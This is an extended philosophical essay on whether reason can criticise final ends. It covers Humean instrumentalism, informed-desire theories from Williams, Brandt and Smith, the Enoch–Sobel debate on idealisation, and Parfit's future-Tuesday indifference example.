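Korsgaard thinks she can explain the authority of the rule about means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that "willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end", which includes a commitment to the means. Someone who intends to see the dentist but won't call to make an appointment is then failing by a standard she has set for herself. Such failure is still possible, since people can have commitments and not live up to them.

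Korsgaard adds that to will an end, a person must see it as good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, objects that people often pursue ends they don't endorse, and do so cleverly. In one of his examples, a teacher wants to go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term. She may go without accepting that the pleasures of the beach give her any reason to skip her class. Suppose she intends to go and knows she must catch the next bus, but doesn't intend to catch it. She has broken the instrumental rule, but if she never endorsed the trip, Korsgaard can't explain why the rule applied to her.

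Wallace keeps the idea that choosing is committing oneself to a plan, but drops the requirement that the person approve of the plan. In the same paper he tries to derive the instrumental rule from rules about belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the steps. Take Beate, who intends to buy shoes today and believes she can do so only if she intends to leave right now. Wallace supposes that because she intends to buy the shoes, she believes she can. But if she is aware that she doesn't intend to leave right now, her beliefs also imply that she can't. Her mistake is therefore that her beliefs conflict.

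A Humean should find this appealing, because Hume already allowed reason to judge beliefs, and the derivation doesn't assume that any end is required. But Beate may not have noticed that she hasn't formed the intention to leave, and then her beliefs don't conflict. Perhaps people can also intend what they think they can't do. Anscombe described a man who is certain that he will break down under torture and is nevertheless determined not to.

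Korsgaard also argues that following the rule about means is a condition of being an agent at all. If timidity, idleness or depression always stops someone from pursuing their ends, she says, that person never really wills an end, and they are merely moved by one desire after another. Critics such as Niko Kolodny reply that this gives people a reason not to fail to follow the rule too often. A man who backs out of one dental appointment is still an agent, so the argument doesn't explain what was wrong with backing out.

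Korsgaard's own account therefore leaves some breaches of the rule unexplained, just as she says the Humean's does. This makes it harder to treat the Humean's failure to explain them as a reason to become a Kantian, though the Humean account still has that problem.

### Hubin's groundless reasons

Hubin admits that his theory contains more than a rule about means, because it also holds that all of a person's reasons rest on what they value for its own sake. He denies that this claim needs further justification.

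Hubin first answers the charge that a Humean can't distinguish what people do from what they want. Amelia keeps making remarks that start fights with her overbearing mother. She doesn't want the fights, so a Humean can advise her to stop. Suppose she does stop, hoping that a period of harmony will make her mother less overbearing. If only standing up to her mother would achieve that, then pursuing harmony is also a mistake by the standard of what Amelia values. A Humean can even criticise a final end for its effects. For example, if Amelia can't have a healthy relationship with her mother, wanting one may use up the energy she needs for everything else. Hubin thinks that critics who want ends condemned in themselves are just demanding that the Humean view be false.

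Hubin borrows an analogy from the philosophy of law to explain how reasons can rest on ends that no reason supports. A statute is valid if lawmakers enacted it in the way that some more basic law lays down, but this chain of laws must end somewhere. Hans Kelsen held that the validity of the most basic law is presupposed. H. L. A. Hart thought it was confused to ask what makes the most basic rule valid, because that rule sets the test for validity within a legal system. It is neither valid nor invalid, and it is in force because people accept it. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which people used to check other lengths but couldn't sensibly check for correctness. Similarly, Hubin holds that an action is rationally advisable if it stands in the right relation to a person's ends, but that the ends themselves are neither advisable nor inadvisable. He therefore rejects the claim that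 an end can pass on reasons only if there are reasons for it.

This does show that the Humean view is consistent, but it also limits what the view claims. A lawyer can say what the law of a vicious regime requires without thinking that anybody should obey it. In the same way, Hubin says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in his sense of the word. So his theory doesn't tell people what to do, all things considered, and he says plainly that it isn't meant to. A value-based theorist can then agree that tomorrow's operation best serves Cecile's ends and still say that she should go in today. Hubin's claim is about what is advisable from a person's own point of view, and it leaves room for other standards.

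### Dreier's tortoise

James Dreier tries to show that the instrumental rule has a special status that moral rules lack. He uses a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles gets him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still won't accept the conclusion. More premises won't help, because he doesn't draw inferences from the premises he has.

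The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the practical version. A person intends an end and knows the necessary means but doesn't intend to take them. We might try to help by giving this person the further end of being instrumentally rational. They don't take the means to the ends they already have, though, so they won't take the means to this one. Dreier infers that nobody can give reasons to a person who doesn't accept the instrumental rule, and that all ultimate reasons are therefore instrumental.

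The first of these conclusions is plausible, and it gives the Humean a reply to Hampton. Moral and instrumental demands differ in a principled way, because a person who rejects morality can still respond to other reasons, whereas a person who never connects ends with means can't respond to any reason that calls for taking a means.

Dreier's second conclusion doesn't follow. People can't learn from books unless they can read, but that doesn't determine what the books contain. Similarly, people may need the instrumental rule to act on any reason, but some of those reasons may still come from the badness of agony rather than from what they want. Carroll's original story also doesn't show that evidence gives people reasons for belief only if they are disposed to draw the right conclusions, because the tortoise has an excellent reason to accept the conclusion even though he ignores it.

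Peter Railton concludes more modestly that a sceptic can't treat instrumental rationality as just one more end to drop at will. But the sceptic can treat it as a capacity and ask why anyone should exercise it.

### Finlay's denial

Korsgaard and Hampton argue that the instrumental rule needs the support of other demands of reason. Finlay accepts much of their case, but he thinks no demands of reason are independent of desire, so he concludes that there is no instrumental rule either.

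Finlay sets two tests for any proposed rule of reason. It must be possible to violate, and it must be so clearly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He argues that some versions of the instrumental rule pass the first test and others pass the second, but none passes both. If having an end just means wanting something, people can easily fail to take the means, but it isn't reasonable to demand that they take them. For example, it isn't reasonable to demand that everyone who wants world peace take the means to it. Finlay therefore looks for a stronger sense of having an end, one that involves resolve. The stronger the sense, the more tempting it is to say that someone who won't take a step they know to be necessary doesn't really have the end.

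This is the most consistent Humean reply, since it leaves no "ought" to explain, but it depends on denying that anyone ever intends an end and knowingly neglects the means. That denial is sometimes right, because people do profess ends they have given up. It is much less convincing about a depressed man who intends to answer a friend's letter, feels worse every day that he doesn't, and still doesn't write back. His distress makes sense only if he still has the end. Finlay's second test is also very demanding, because few principles are beyond intelligible challenge.

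In his reply, Finlay also gives up half of Humean instrumentalism. If nobody can break the instrumental rule, people can choose means irrationally only by having the wrong beliefs. A Humean who wants to keep the rule would do better to accept it as a requirement of coherence and admit that nothing about means explains its authority.

### Broome's argument about describing options

A Humean who accepts one requirement of coherence will probably accept others. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) calls a Humean extreme if they think that no preference or pattern of preferences can be irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference can be irrational, but thinks that some sets of preferences can be. The standard example is a set that violates transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C mustn't prefer C to A.

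In Broome's example, Maurice chooses staying home over visiting Rome, Rome over a mountaineering trip, and mountaineering over staying home. His preferences seem to run in a circle, and a travel agent could exploit them. If Maurice holds a ticket for the mountains, he should be willing to pay a dollar to swap it for Rome, another dollar to swap Rome for staying home, and a third to swap that for the mountains. He then has the ticket he started with and is three dollars poorer.

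But Maurice has an explanation. Staying home when he could have gone to the mountains would make him feel like a coward, while staying home when he could have gone to Rome wouldn't. So he doesn't regard staying home as a single option, and he ranks four outcomes:

1. staying home, having turned down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying home, having turned down the mountains.

Hubin describes a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays to move from the jacuzzi to the sauna, from the sauna to the pool, and from the pool back to the jacuzzi. He has spent three dollars and is back where he began, but nobody thinks he has been cheated, because he wanted some time in each room. Those wants are not circular, and each of his three choices follows from them. It is often perfectly reasonable to explain apparently circular choices this way.

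The trouble is that the same trick works for every circle. Suppose that we always describe an option partly by what the person turned down to get it. Maurice's three choices then look like this:

| Choice | What he takes | What he leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home or Rome | Home instead of Rome | Rome instead of home |
| Rome or mountains | Rome instead of the mountains | The mountains instead of Rome |
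| Mountains or home | The mountains instead of home | Home instead of the mountains |

There are now six outcomes, and none of them appears in more than one row. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, as "A over B" and "B over C" share B. So it doesn't apply to these choices, and it wouldn't have applied if Maurice had chosen differently. It could still restrict preferences between outcomes in different rows, such as "home instead of Rome" and "the mountains instead of home". But nobody could offer him a choice between those two, because what he turned down is part of each outcome.

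Broome considers two ways to stop this. We could count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could count them as different but say that reason requires Maurice to be indifferent when the difference doesn't justify a preference. Both options imply that some differences are irrational to care about, which a Humean can't say. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either stop being a Humean or admit that reason allows any pattern of choices.

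Dreier suggests a promising answer, which is to ask Maurice whether he cares what he turned down. If he would be ashamed to stay home after refusing the mountains, the finer description is accurate and his preferences are consistent. If he hadn't noticed the circle, or noticed it and didn't care about the difference, the finer description is just an excuse and his preferences are irrational. Transitivity then rules out some preferences, and the Humean never has to say what is worth caring about, because the test appeals only to what Maurice does care about.

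Dreier tests Maurice's preferences by asking whether he would rather stay home after turning down Rome than go mountaineering. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* objects that this test is too narrow. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed home. Nothing about her feelings suggests that she would pass the test, yet her choices make sense. The Humean can fix this by looking for differences in any of the options. Mauricette distinguishes two kinds of visit to Rome, and she ranks Rome instead of the mountains first, followed by mountaineering, home, and Rome instead of home.

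The same paper offers its own defence of the moderate Humean. Decision theory, the formal theory of consistent choice, assumes that the description of a problem includes everything that matters to the person. Maurice therefore can't say both that three outcomes capture everything he cares about and that he needs four. Once he settles on a description, transitivity applies to his preferences among its outcomes. This is a fair account of how decision theorists work, but it doesn't explain what makes a description the right one, and Broome's challenge applies again to that question.

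So the Humean does need Dreier's idea that the right description depends on what the person cares about, and caring has to involve more than choosing. If people counted as caring about a difference whenever their choices would otherwise be inconsistent, no one's choices could ever be inconsistent. Korsgaard attributed the same mistake to Hume when she said he read people's ends off their conduct. In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) instead proposes, roughly, that something matters to a person if they would be pleased to imagine it fully and vividly, or pained to imagine its opposite, when sober, awake and undistracted. Suppose Maurice pictures an evening at home after turning down the mountains, and then one after turning down Rome, and feels exactly the same about both. Then he probably doesn't care about the difference, and his preferences really are circular.

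With caring understood in this way, a moderate Humean can answer Broome. But the answer makes transitivity a weak test, because anyone who sincerely cares about a difference will pass, however silly the difference is. Cecile sincerely cares whether her pain falls on a Tuesday. A full description of her options therefore includes the day, and under that description her preference for tomorrow's operation needn't be part of any circle. To find fault with her, a critic would have to say, as Parfit does, that the day of the week is an arbitrary thing to care about.

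## What full information and reflection would correct

Coherence doesn't rule out Cecile's preference, but desire-based theorists can also criticise what people want by asking what they would want if they knew more, pictured the outcome better or thought it through. A person's informed desires are the ones she would have with full relevant information and no mistakes of reasoning. On many desire-based theories, her reasons come from these desires rather than her current ones.

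The conditions of full information and reflection can't specify which ends are worth having. If a theorist says people have reason to do whatever they would want were they wise enough to want only worthwhile things, that theorist holds a value-based theory. The conditions can include facts, imagination and reasoning, as long as they don't specify in advance which ends these must lead to.

Bernard Williams, Richard Brandt and Michael Smith each worked out a procedure of this kind. To compare them, suppose that Nora's grandmother taught her as a child that dancing was filthy, and that at forty Nora still can't stand the idea of it. She doesn't avoid it for the sake of anything else, so her aversion is final in the same sense as a final end.

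### Williams and the sound deliberative route

Williams starts with everything that already motivates a person, including loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects as well as desires. Deliberation can add motivations to this set or remove them, which produces a range of things the person has some reason to do. Williams (1995), in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, says that someone has a reason to do something only if they could decide to do it by "a sound deliberative route" from the motivations they already have.

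A desire that depends on a false belief doesn't give a person a reason to act. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams points out that there are two ways to describe a man who mistakes petrol for gin. If he wants to drink what is in the bottle in front of him, he wants it only because he is wrong about what it is. If he wants gin, his only mistake is thinking that this bottle would satisfy that desire. Either way, he has no reason to drink from it. People can also have reasons they don't know about. If the man wants gin and the next bottle contains it, he has a reason to reach for that one.

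Imagination is part of the route too, and it can create desires as well as remove them.

Suppose Nora's aversion depends partly on a belief that everyone would stare at her. If nobody would stare, that part of the aversion gives her no reason to stay away. If she also pictures the evening accurately, with her friends there and music she likes, she might find that she wants to go. But she might still feel sick. Then she has a reason to stay at home, wherever the aversion came from, although her fondness for her friends may give her a stronger reason to go.

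The limits of deliberation are unclear. Williams says that no fixed boundary separates rational thought from "inspiration and conversion", and he thinks a good theory should preserve this vagueness. If Nora would come to want to dance only after a month in Buenos Aires with a friend who loves tango, there may be no answer to whether she has a reason to dance now.

Williams still thinks some claims about reasons fall outside any such route. In his example from Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family press him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. His family might insist that there is a reason for him to enlist even if nothing he cares about could lead him to it. Williams asks what Owen would come to believe if he agreed with them. A rousing speech might win him over, but a philosopher who believes in such reasons needs Owen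 to be getting something right, not just giving in to rhetoric. Williams thinks this philosopher has to claim that correct deliberation would make Owen want to enlist whatever he wanted at the start. Williams can't see how it could, because Owen would have no motivation to deliberate from. He adds that the family almost certainly don't mean anything like this.

A value-based theorist will reply that deliberating correctly includes recognising what is worth doing, and that this recognition needn't begin from a desire. Williams hasn't shown that such recognition is impossible, but his opponents must explain how it works. The Wingraves' appeal to family tradition shows how easily people claim to have recognised a reason when they haven't.

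### Brandt and repeated exposure to the facts

Brandt's procedure is closer to therapy than to deliberation. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt drew on research into psychotherapies that confront patients with facts about what they want. These methods can change how patients act, and Brandt inferred that they do this by changing what patients desire. He called his own version "cognitive psychotherapy", although it doesn't require a therapist.

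The procedure starts with something a person wants or dislikes apart from its consequences. She repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt calls a desire rational if this process would preserve or produce it, and irrational if the process would extinguish it. He rules out evaluative language, rewards, punishments, artificial relaxation and appeals to anyone's prestige, because any of these could bring in somebody else's values. So Nora's friends can't help by calling her a prude.

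Brandt thinks people acquire many desires by association, often by accident. A child who has been bitten once may go on to fear every dog. Someone may learn from other people to look down on a low-status job that they have never tried and would enjoy. Nora's case seems similar, since her aversion to dancing comes from her grandmother's scolding and not from any experience of dancing. Whenever an invitation makes her flinch, she could remind herself of this and picture what dancing is like. If the aversion would fade after she had done this enough times, it is irrational on Brandt's definition.

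This goes further than Hume, because Nora may have no false beliefs about dancing. Brandt criticises her aversion because it wouldn't withstand vivid attention to facts she may already know.

Brandt accepts that some desires would survive full information and reflection because people learned them so firmly in childhood, and that his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett thinks this is a serious mistake. A man may eat compulsively even though he knows the danger, or keep drinking after he has lost his family, his job and his friends. If thinking about the facts wouldn't remove his craving, Brandt has to call it rational.

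A Humean can partly answer this by pointing out that the drinker presumably wants his family back, so his drinking is irrational by the standard of his other ends, whatever we call the craving. Sennett also suggests a better set of labels, on which a desire is irrational if the facts would weaken it, rational if they would create or strengthen it, and neither if they would make no difference. Hume should accept the last category, since he thought that passions in themselves are neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

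Brandt's procedure also has a problem that better labels don't fix. Suppose Nora's sister had the same upbringing, knows the same facts and has the same aversion. Under Brandt's procedure, her aversion would fade within a week, but Nora's never would. Brandt must then criticise the sister's aversion and not Nora's, although the only difference is how deeply each of them absorbed the lesson. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes this kind of complaint. It argues that Brandt conflates conditioning with reasoning, and that his procedure separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational from irrational.

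The procedure can also remove desires that have nothing wrong with them. Someone who vividly pictured the workings of his gut every time he sat down to lunch might well lose his appetite. Everything he pictured would be true, but it wouldn't show that he had been wrong to want lunch.

### Smith's fully rational adviser

Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), builds on Williams's account but thinks deliberation can do more. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, notes that Smith is mainly concerned with what Williams says about deliberation.

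Smith's procedure considers all of a person's desires together. It replaces her false beliefs with true ones and supplies any relevant facts she lacks. It then adjusts her desires until they form a more coherent and unified set, much as people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. Someone who wants to help a friend, a neighbour and a stranded motorist might acquire a general desire to help people in trouble. That desire would make sense of the others and might lead her to drop an exception she had been making for people she finds annoying.

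On this view, a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her actual self to do, given her real circumstances and weaknesses. Smith illustrates this with Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is furious after a bad loss. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake the winner's hand. But in his actual state, he would probably hit the winner with his racket if he got that close. His fully rational self would therefore advise him to leave the court at once.

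Nora's adviser might notice that she loves music, exercise and her friends' company, and that she long ago dropped her grandmother's other rules. The aversion to dancing fits nothing else she cares about, so the adviser may well lack it, even if Nora could never get rid of it herself. This avoids Brandt's problem with stubborn desires. The adviser still might not want Nora to go to a party tomorrow, because she would be miserable there, and might instead suggest a lesson with one friend in the kitchen.

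It is less clear that reason requires this sort of unity. A man who loves boxing, stamps and Bach isn't making a mistake just because no general desire connects them. There is also more than one way to unify a set of desires. Nora could remove the conflict by losing her aversion to dancing, but also by losing her taste for music and parties. Smith needs some reason to think that the first change is the rational one.

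### If all the advisers agreed

Smith thinks that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what anyone should do in given circumstances, whatever they wanted to begin with. In support, he says that people who argue about reasons seem to disagree about a single question, which would make no sense if each were only describing where their own desires led. He also thinks that reasons would be arbitrary if they depended on what a person happened to want at the start, and he points out that moral argument has settled bitter disagreements, including the one about slavery. He accepts that if rational people wouldn't converge, there are no normative reasons at all.

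If Smith is right about convergence, Hume's conclusion is false. Suppose someone has a final end that no fully rational person would have. Even if he has no false beliefs and the end fits well with everything else he wants, he would lose it if he reasoned correctly, whatever else he cared about. That seems to be all anyone could mean by calling an end contrary to reason. In Cecile's case, if fully rational people would all want to avoid agony on Tuesdays, her own adviser would want her to have the operation today.

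Smith's theory would still be desire-based in form, since it explains reasons by what people would want. But people's actual final ends would only be the starting point of deliberation and would not affect its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly lists Smith as a realist about reasons who thinks truths about them reduce to truths that natural science could in principle study.

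The evidence for convergence is weak. People who argued about slavery shared a great deal, including sympathy for others and a dislike of pain, and many defenders of slavery had false beliefs about the people they enslaved. Agreement in such cases doesn't suggest that reasoning would lead to agreement among people who shared no basic concerns. Smith's demand for unity doesn't obviously help either, because someone with very odd concerns could make the rest of her desires fit them.

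A Humean can therefore keep the adviser and give up convergence. Each person's reasons would then depend on what that person cares about, which is roughly Williams's view. Smith thinks these wouldn't be reasons in the ordinary sense. But Nora's adviser could still tell her something useful about her life, even if other people's advisers would want something different.

### The man who counts blades of grass

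Without convergence, some very strange ends will pass all of these tests. John Rawls described the best-known example in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls held that a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose with full knowledge of the relevant facts and after careful thought about the consequences. He imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems.

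Rawls says that if a man spent his time counting grass, we would first look for an explanation other than enjoyment. Perhaps he is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no way to change him, Rawls accepts that the best life for him is built around counting grass.

Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, uses the same man as an example against the view that reason only finds means to given ends. She adds the billionaire Howard Hughes, who in his last years wanted to lie drugged in a dark, dirty room, watching old films and seeing nobody while he accumulated land and money. Piper thinks such ends are obviously irrational and that this view can't explain why.

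An informed-desire theorist can say more about Hughes than someone who takes his ends as given. If Hughes had been free of the drugs and able to picture life outside that room accurately, he might not have wanted to stay there. This argument doesn't apply to the grass counter, because Rawls stipulates that no such correction would change what he wants.

But Rawls's man is a poor counterexample, because he *enjoys* counting. Most value-based theorists think enjoyment is worth having, so they too should tell him to carry on. It's hard to see how his life would go better if he gave up his only pleasure to sit through concerts that bored him. Calling his hobby good for him doesn't imply that it is admirable, or that anyone else should take it up.

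The theories differ if we suppose instead that the man gets no pleasure from counting and just wants to do it, and that he would still want to after accurately imagining how joyless it would be. Rawls's definition still seems to make counting good for him. A value-based theorist can say that nothing about it would be good, and most people would probably agree. Fehige can sometimes avoid Rawls's conclusion, because on his account a person wants something only if fully imagining it would please them. If the thought of counting doesn't please the man, he doesn't want to count in the relevant sense. But if the thought delights him and only the counting is joyless, Fehige has to accept that counting grass is one of the man's ends.

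The theories also disagree about a treatment that would let him enjoy friendship and mathematics as much as grass. A value-based theorist can recommend it because friendship is worth having, but a desire-based theorist can recommend it only if the man would want it once he knew what it offered, and even then he might not want it.

So a desire-based theorist can readily accept Rawls's verdict on the original case. The joyless version is a real problem for the theory, though perhaps a small one, since it is hard to believe that anyone who saw such a life clearly would want it.

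### Why not go by what people actually want?

David Enoch doubts that desire-based theorists are entitled to any of these procedures. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), he compares them to fixing a watch. People clean a watch and check its battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and cleaning the watch would be pointless. Similarly, improving people's desires makes sense if better desires are a better guide to what is good for them, but on a desire-based theory, their desires are what make things good for them.

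This leaves desire-based theorists with an awkward choice. They can go by actual desires, which Enoch thinks is the natural position for them, but this gives absurd results, such as telling a man to drink petrol. Going by informed desires gives better results, but then they seem to have chosen the procedure because they already knew which results were right. Enoch exempts theorists who think ordinary ideas about value are confused and are offering a replacement.

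Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that the purpose of information is instead to show people what they are choosing. His example is a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might vary the order of the flavours, have her clean her palate between them, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They only want her to judge what each flavour is really like, so they don't need to know the right answer in advance or think that one flavour is better than the rest.

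Sobel thinks the same about desires in general. If someone wants a thing because she has a false picture of it, then in one sense she wants what she imagines rather than the thing itself. An informed desire is a desire for the object as it really is. So someone who thinks that desires make things good for people already has grounds to prefer informed ones. Sobel is writing about what is good for a person, but he thinks the argument also applies to reasons for action.

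This reply also helps with a problem for Brandt. If the point of information is to show people what an option is like, facts about digestion are irrelevant to lunch, because picturing one's gut doesn't show what eating a sandwich is like. A desire-based theorist can therefore leave those facts out without deciding in advance that lunch is good.

Enoch might say that informed desires are too remote from the actual person. Desire-based theories appeal partly because they don't impose a good on people that means nothing to them, and the desires of a perfectly informed double may seem just as foreign. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors who ask locals which restaurants are good don't feel that their new wish to eat somewhere is alien because it depends on information they lacked an hour ago. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, Sobel adds that people trust their desires most in matters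 of taste, where they are also best informed, since someone with ice cream in her mouth knows exactly what she is judging.

Fehige's account suggests that even actual desires involve some idealisation. A plumber busy with a dripping tap isn't thinking about his children, but they still matter to him. To explain this, we have to say how he would feel if he thought about the children themselves, not just the words for them. If that is right, Enoch can't simply contrast informed desires with actual ones, because having a desire already depends partly on how a person would respond to an accurate thought.

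Sobel's reply is strongest for experiences, where most of what there is to know about an option is what it is like. But the reply requires an accurate forecast of every option, which Sobel has argued may be impossible. For example, nobody could compare all their possible first kisses, because they can experience only one kiss as their first. An AI that tried to act on a person's informed preferences would face the same difficulty. Enoch wasn't persuaded by Sobel's reply and wrote a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

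Still, the reply answers the charge that informed desires have no rationale except that they give the right answers. It also limits what information can correct. If Nora learns exactly what dancing is like and still hates it, she hates dancing as it really is, and on Sobel's view her aversion has as much authority as anyone's love of it. Cecile already knows how long and how much each operation would hurt. Unless she has failed to imagine Tuesday's agony properly, more information won't change her mind.

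## Future-Tuesday indifference and the charge of arbitrariness

Kauppinen modelled Cecile on a man designed to pass the tests of true belief, coherence and information, so she passes them too. Parfit (1984) invented this man in *Reasons and Persons* to show that a pattern of concern can be irrational even when it rests on no mistaken belief. Parfit objects that the man draws an arbitrary line.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

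The man is a hedonist in that he cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his experiences will be. He cares equally about all of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. When a Tuesday comes, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him.

Parfit rules out the obvious excuses. The man knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt much more. He agrees that the person on the operating table will be just as much him. He knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar, with a name taken from a false religion. He has no other belief that might justify his indifference, which Parfit calls "a bare fact". He differs a little from Cecile, who believes that she has no reason to avoid pain on future Tuesdays. Someone could try to argue her out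 of that belief, but the Tuesday man needn't have any opinion about reasons.

The stipulations matter because people sometimes have good grounds for choosing the worse of two pains. They may see it as a penance, or hope that it will strengthen their will or make them wiser. Someone might also schedule the dentist, the tax return and the call to the landlord for Tuesday so as to enjoy the other six days, but any other day would serve that purpose as well. This person would still want an anaesthetic at the dentist, whereas the man with future-Tuesday indifference doesn't care on Monday whether he will get one.

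Parfit uses "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. Like Millgram, he denies that reason concerns only beliefs, and he says that a desire can be at fault simply because it gives a person no reason to act on it. Some of Hume's followers won't call any desire irrational. Parfit says that this difference is trivial if they agree that some desires provide no good reasons. But most desire-based theorists can't agree that a desire that survives full information provides no good reasons, so the disagreement about the Tuesday man isn't only about the word "irrational".

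### Ten units against two

Suppose Tuesday's operation would cause 10 units of pain and Wednesday's would cause 2. On Monday the man gives future Tuesdays a weight of 0 and every other day a weight of 1. If ordinary concern returns at midnight, Tuesday's weight rises to 1.

| Operation | Pain | How much it counts on Monday | How much it counts early on Tuesday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 1 × 10 = 10 |
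| Wednesday | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

On Monday he prefers Tuesday's operation, and his preferences are consistent. He ranks every option by how much pain it involves on days other than Tuesday, and a ranking by a single number can't be circular. If the clinic also offers an operation on Thursday that causes 5 units of pain, he ranks Tuesday first, Wednesday second and Thursday last. A travel agent could exploit Maurice's preferences by selling him his own ticket back, but nobody could exploit this man's Monday preferences in that way.

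He would make the same choice even if he gave pain on future Tuesdays a little weight. At a weight of 0.1, Tuesday's operation would count as 1 unit, and he would still choose it. He would switch to Wednesday only at a weight above 0.2. If he were completely indifferent, with a weight of 0, he would accept 1,000 units on Tuesday to avoid a single unit on Wednesday.

His preference reverses at midnight, when Tuesday is no longer in the future. Suppose he will pay up to $10 to avoid each unit of pain he cares about. On Monday he would pay up to $20 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and early on Tuesday he would pay up to $80 to move it back. If the clinic charged him $15 for the first change and $50 for the second, he would end up with his original Wednesday operation and be $65 poorer.

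This only works if he doesn't foresee that he will change his mind. If he does foresee it, he can refuse the first swap, because he would pay $65 and still have the operation on Wednesday. Or he could look for a clinic that doesn't allow cancellations. On Monday he would pay up to $20 for a Tuesday booking that he can't undo, though on Tuesday he will regret making it.

A Humean can fairly criticize making plans that one will predictably try to wreck. But this has little to do with Tuesdays. Someone whose love of opera came and went every other week would have similar trouble with season tickets, though neither loving opera nor being bored by it is irrational. The requirements of coherence described so far also concern what a person thinks and wants at one time, and the man's attitudes are coherent on both Monday and Tuesday. If his indifference lasted through Tuesday itself, his preferences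 wouldn't reverse at all. Parfit must therefore be objecting to something else.

### An unsupported line

Parfit's objection can be put as a short argument:

1. The man cares about pain on other days but not about pain on future Tuesdays.
2. No difference in the pains supports this, because an hour of agony is just as bad on a Tuesday.
3. It is irrational to care less about one of two pains when no difference between them supports doing so.
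4. So the man's pattern of concern is irrational.

Parfit applies the same reasoning to two other invented people. One cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Parfit can't see how pain could matter half as much because it comes after 53 weeks rather than 52, though he says it is perhaps defensible to care less about pain the further away it is, as many people do.

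The other is the Within-a-Mile Altruist, who cares greatly about everyone living less than a mile from his home. He gives generously to the relief fund if a flood hits them, but gives nothing if the flood is a mile and a quarter away. He really does care much less about the suffering of people beyond a mile, and hasn't adopted the limit just to stop himself from giving away all his money.

Parfit thinks that someone who cares about nobody else is deplorable but may not be irrational. The Within-a-Mile Altruist could therefore escape the charge by no longer caring about his neighbours. That sounds perverse, but the charge concerns where a person draws a line rather than how much good they do. The Tuesday man could similarly escape it by becoming indifferent to pain on every future day. Parfit surely wouldn't regard this as an improvement, so he needs a further argument that agony is worth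 avoiding whatever a person cares about.

A Humean might ask why the second step doesn't condemn ordinary likes and dislikes too. Many people can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind other squeaks that are almost the same in pitch and timbre. Parfit replies that this dislike is odd but can't be irrational, because such likes and dislikes are part of the pleasure or pain itself. For someone who hates the sound of chalk, hearing it is unpleasant and hearing the other squeaks isn't, which is an excellent reason to avoid the chalk. But the man's indifference on Monday doesn't make Tuesday's operation hurt less. Parfit therefore applies the charge of arbitrariness to preferences between experiences, taking as given how each one feels. A Humean can accept this distinction, and it stops the Tuesday man from defending his indifference as a matter of taste.

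The third step is harder to defend. According to Parfit, concern is most clearly irrational when a person cares less about something because of a property that is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line", rather than because of an intrinsic difference. But he can't object to every concern that isn't based on an intrinsic difference. A mother may care more about her daughter than about another child exactly like her daughter, even though the children differ only in how they are related to the mother. Parfit himself accepts that people may care more about their own community. So he has to say that being someone's neighbour can matter in a way that living within 1,760 yards of them can't.

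That is plausible, but sharpness doesn't separate the two. Imagine a man whose concern about future pain fades slowly from noon on Sunday, reaches zero at noon on Tuesday and has fully recovered by noon on Thursday. He draws no sharp line, yet he seems just as foolish as the original. Some sharp lines are also unobjectionable. A patient may care a great deal about any cut the surgeon makes before the anaesthetic takes effect, and hardly at all about one she makes a minute later. The day of the week seems arbitrary because it seems irrelevant to how much a pain matters. A Humean will answer that it is irrelevant to what most people care about, but not to what the Tuesday man cares about. Broome reached the same standoff when he asked which differences between options it is rational to care about.

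Perhaps coherence could settle the matter if it included unity. Smith's fully rational adviser would presumably drop the exception for Tuesdays, because a desire to avoid pain is simpler than a desire to avoid pain except on Tuesdays. But a desire to avoid anyone's pain is also simpler than a desire to avoid only one's own. By the same reasoning, the adviser would drop people's special concern for themselves, then for their children, and so on. Having no preferences would be simplest of all. A theorist who uses unity against the Tuesday man needs some way to stop the simplification before that point, and the obvious way is to say which differences really matter. That is a judgment about value, so it isn't available to a Humean.

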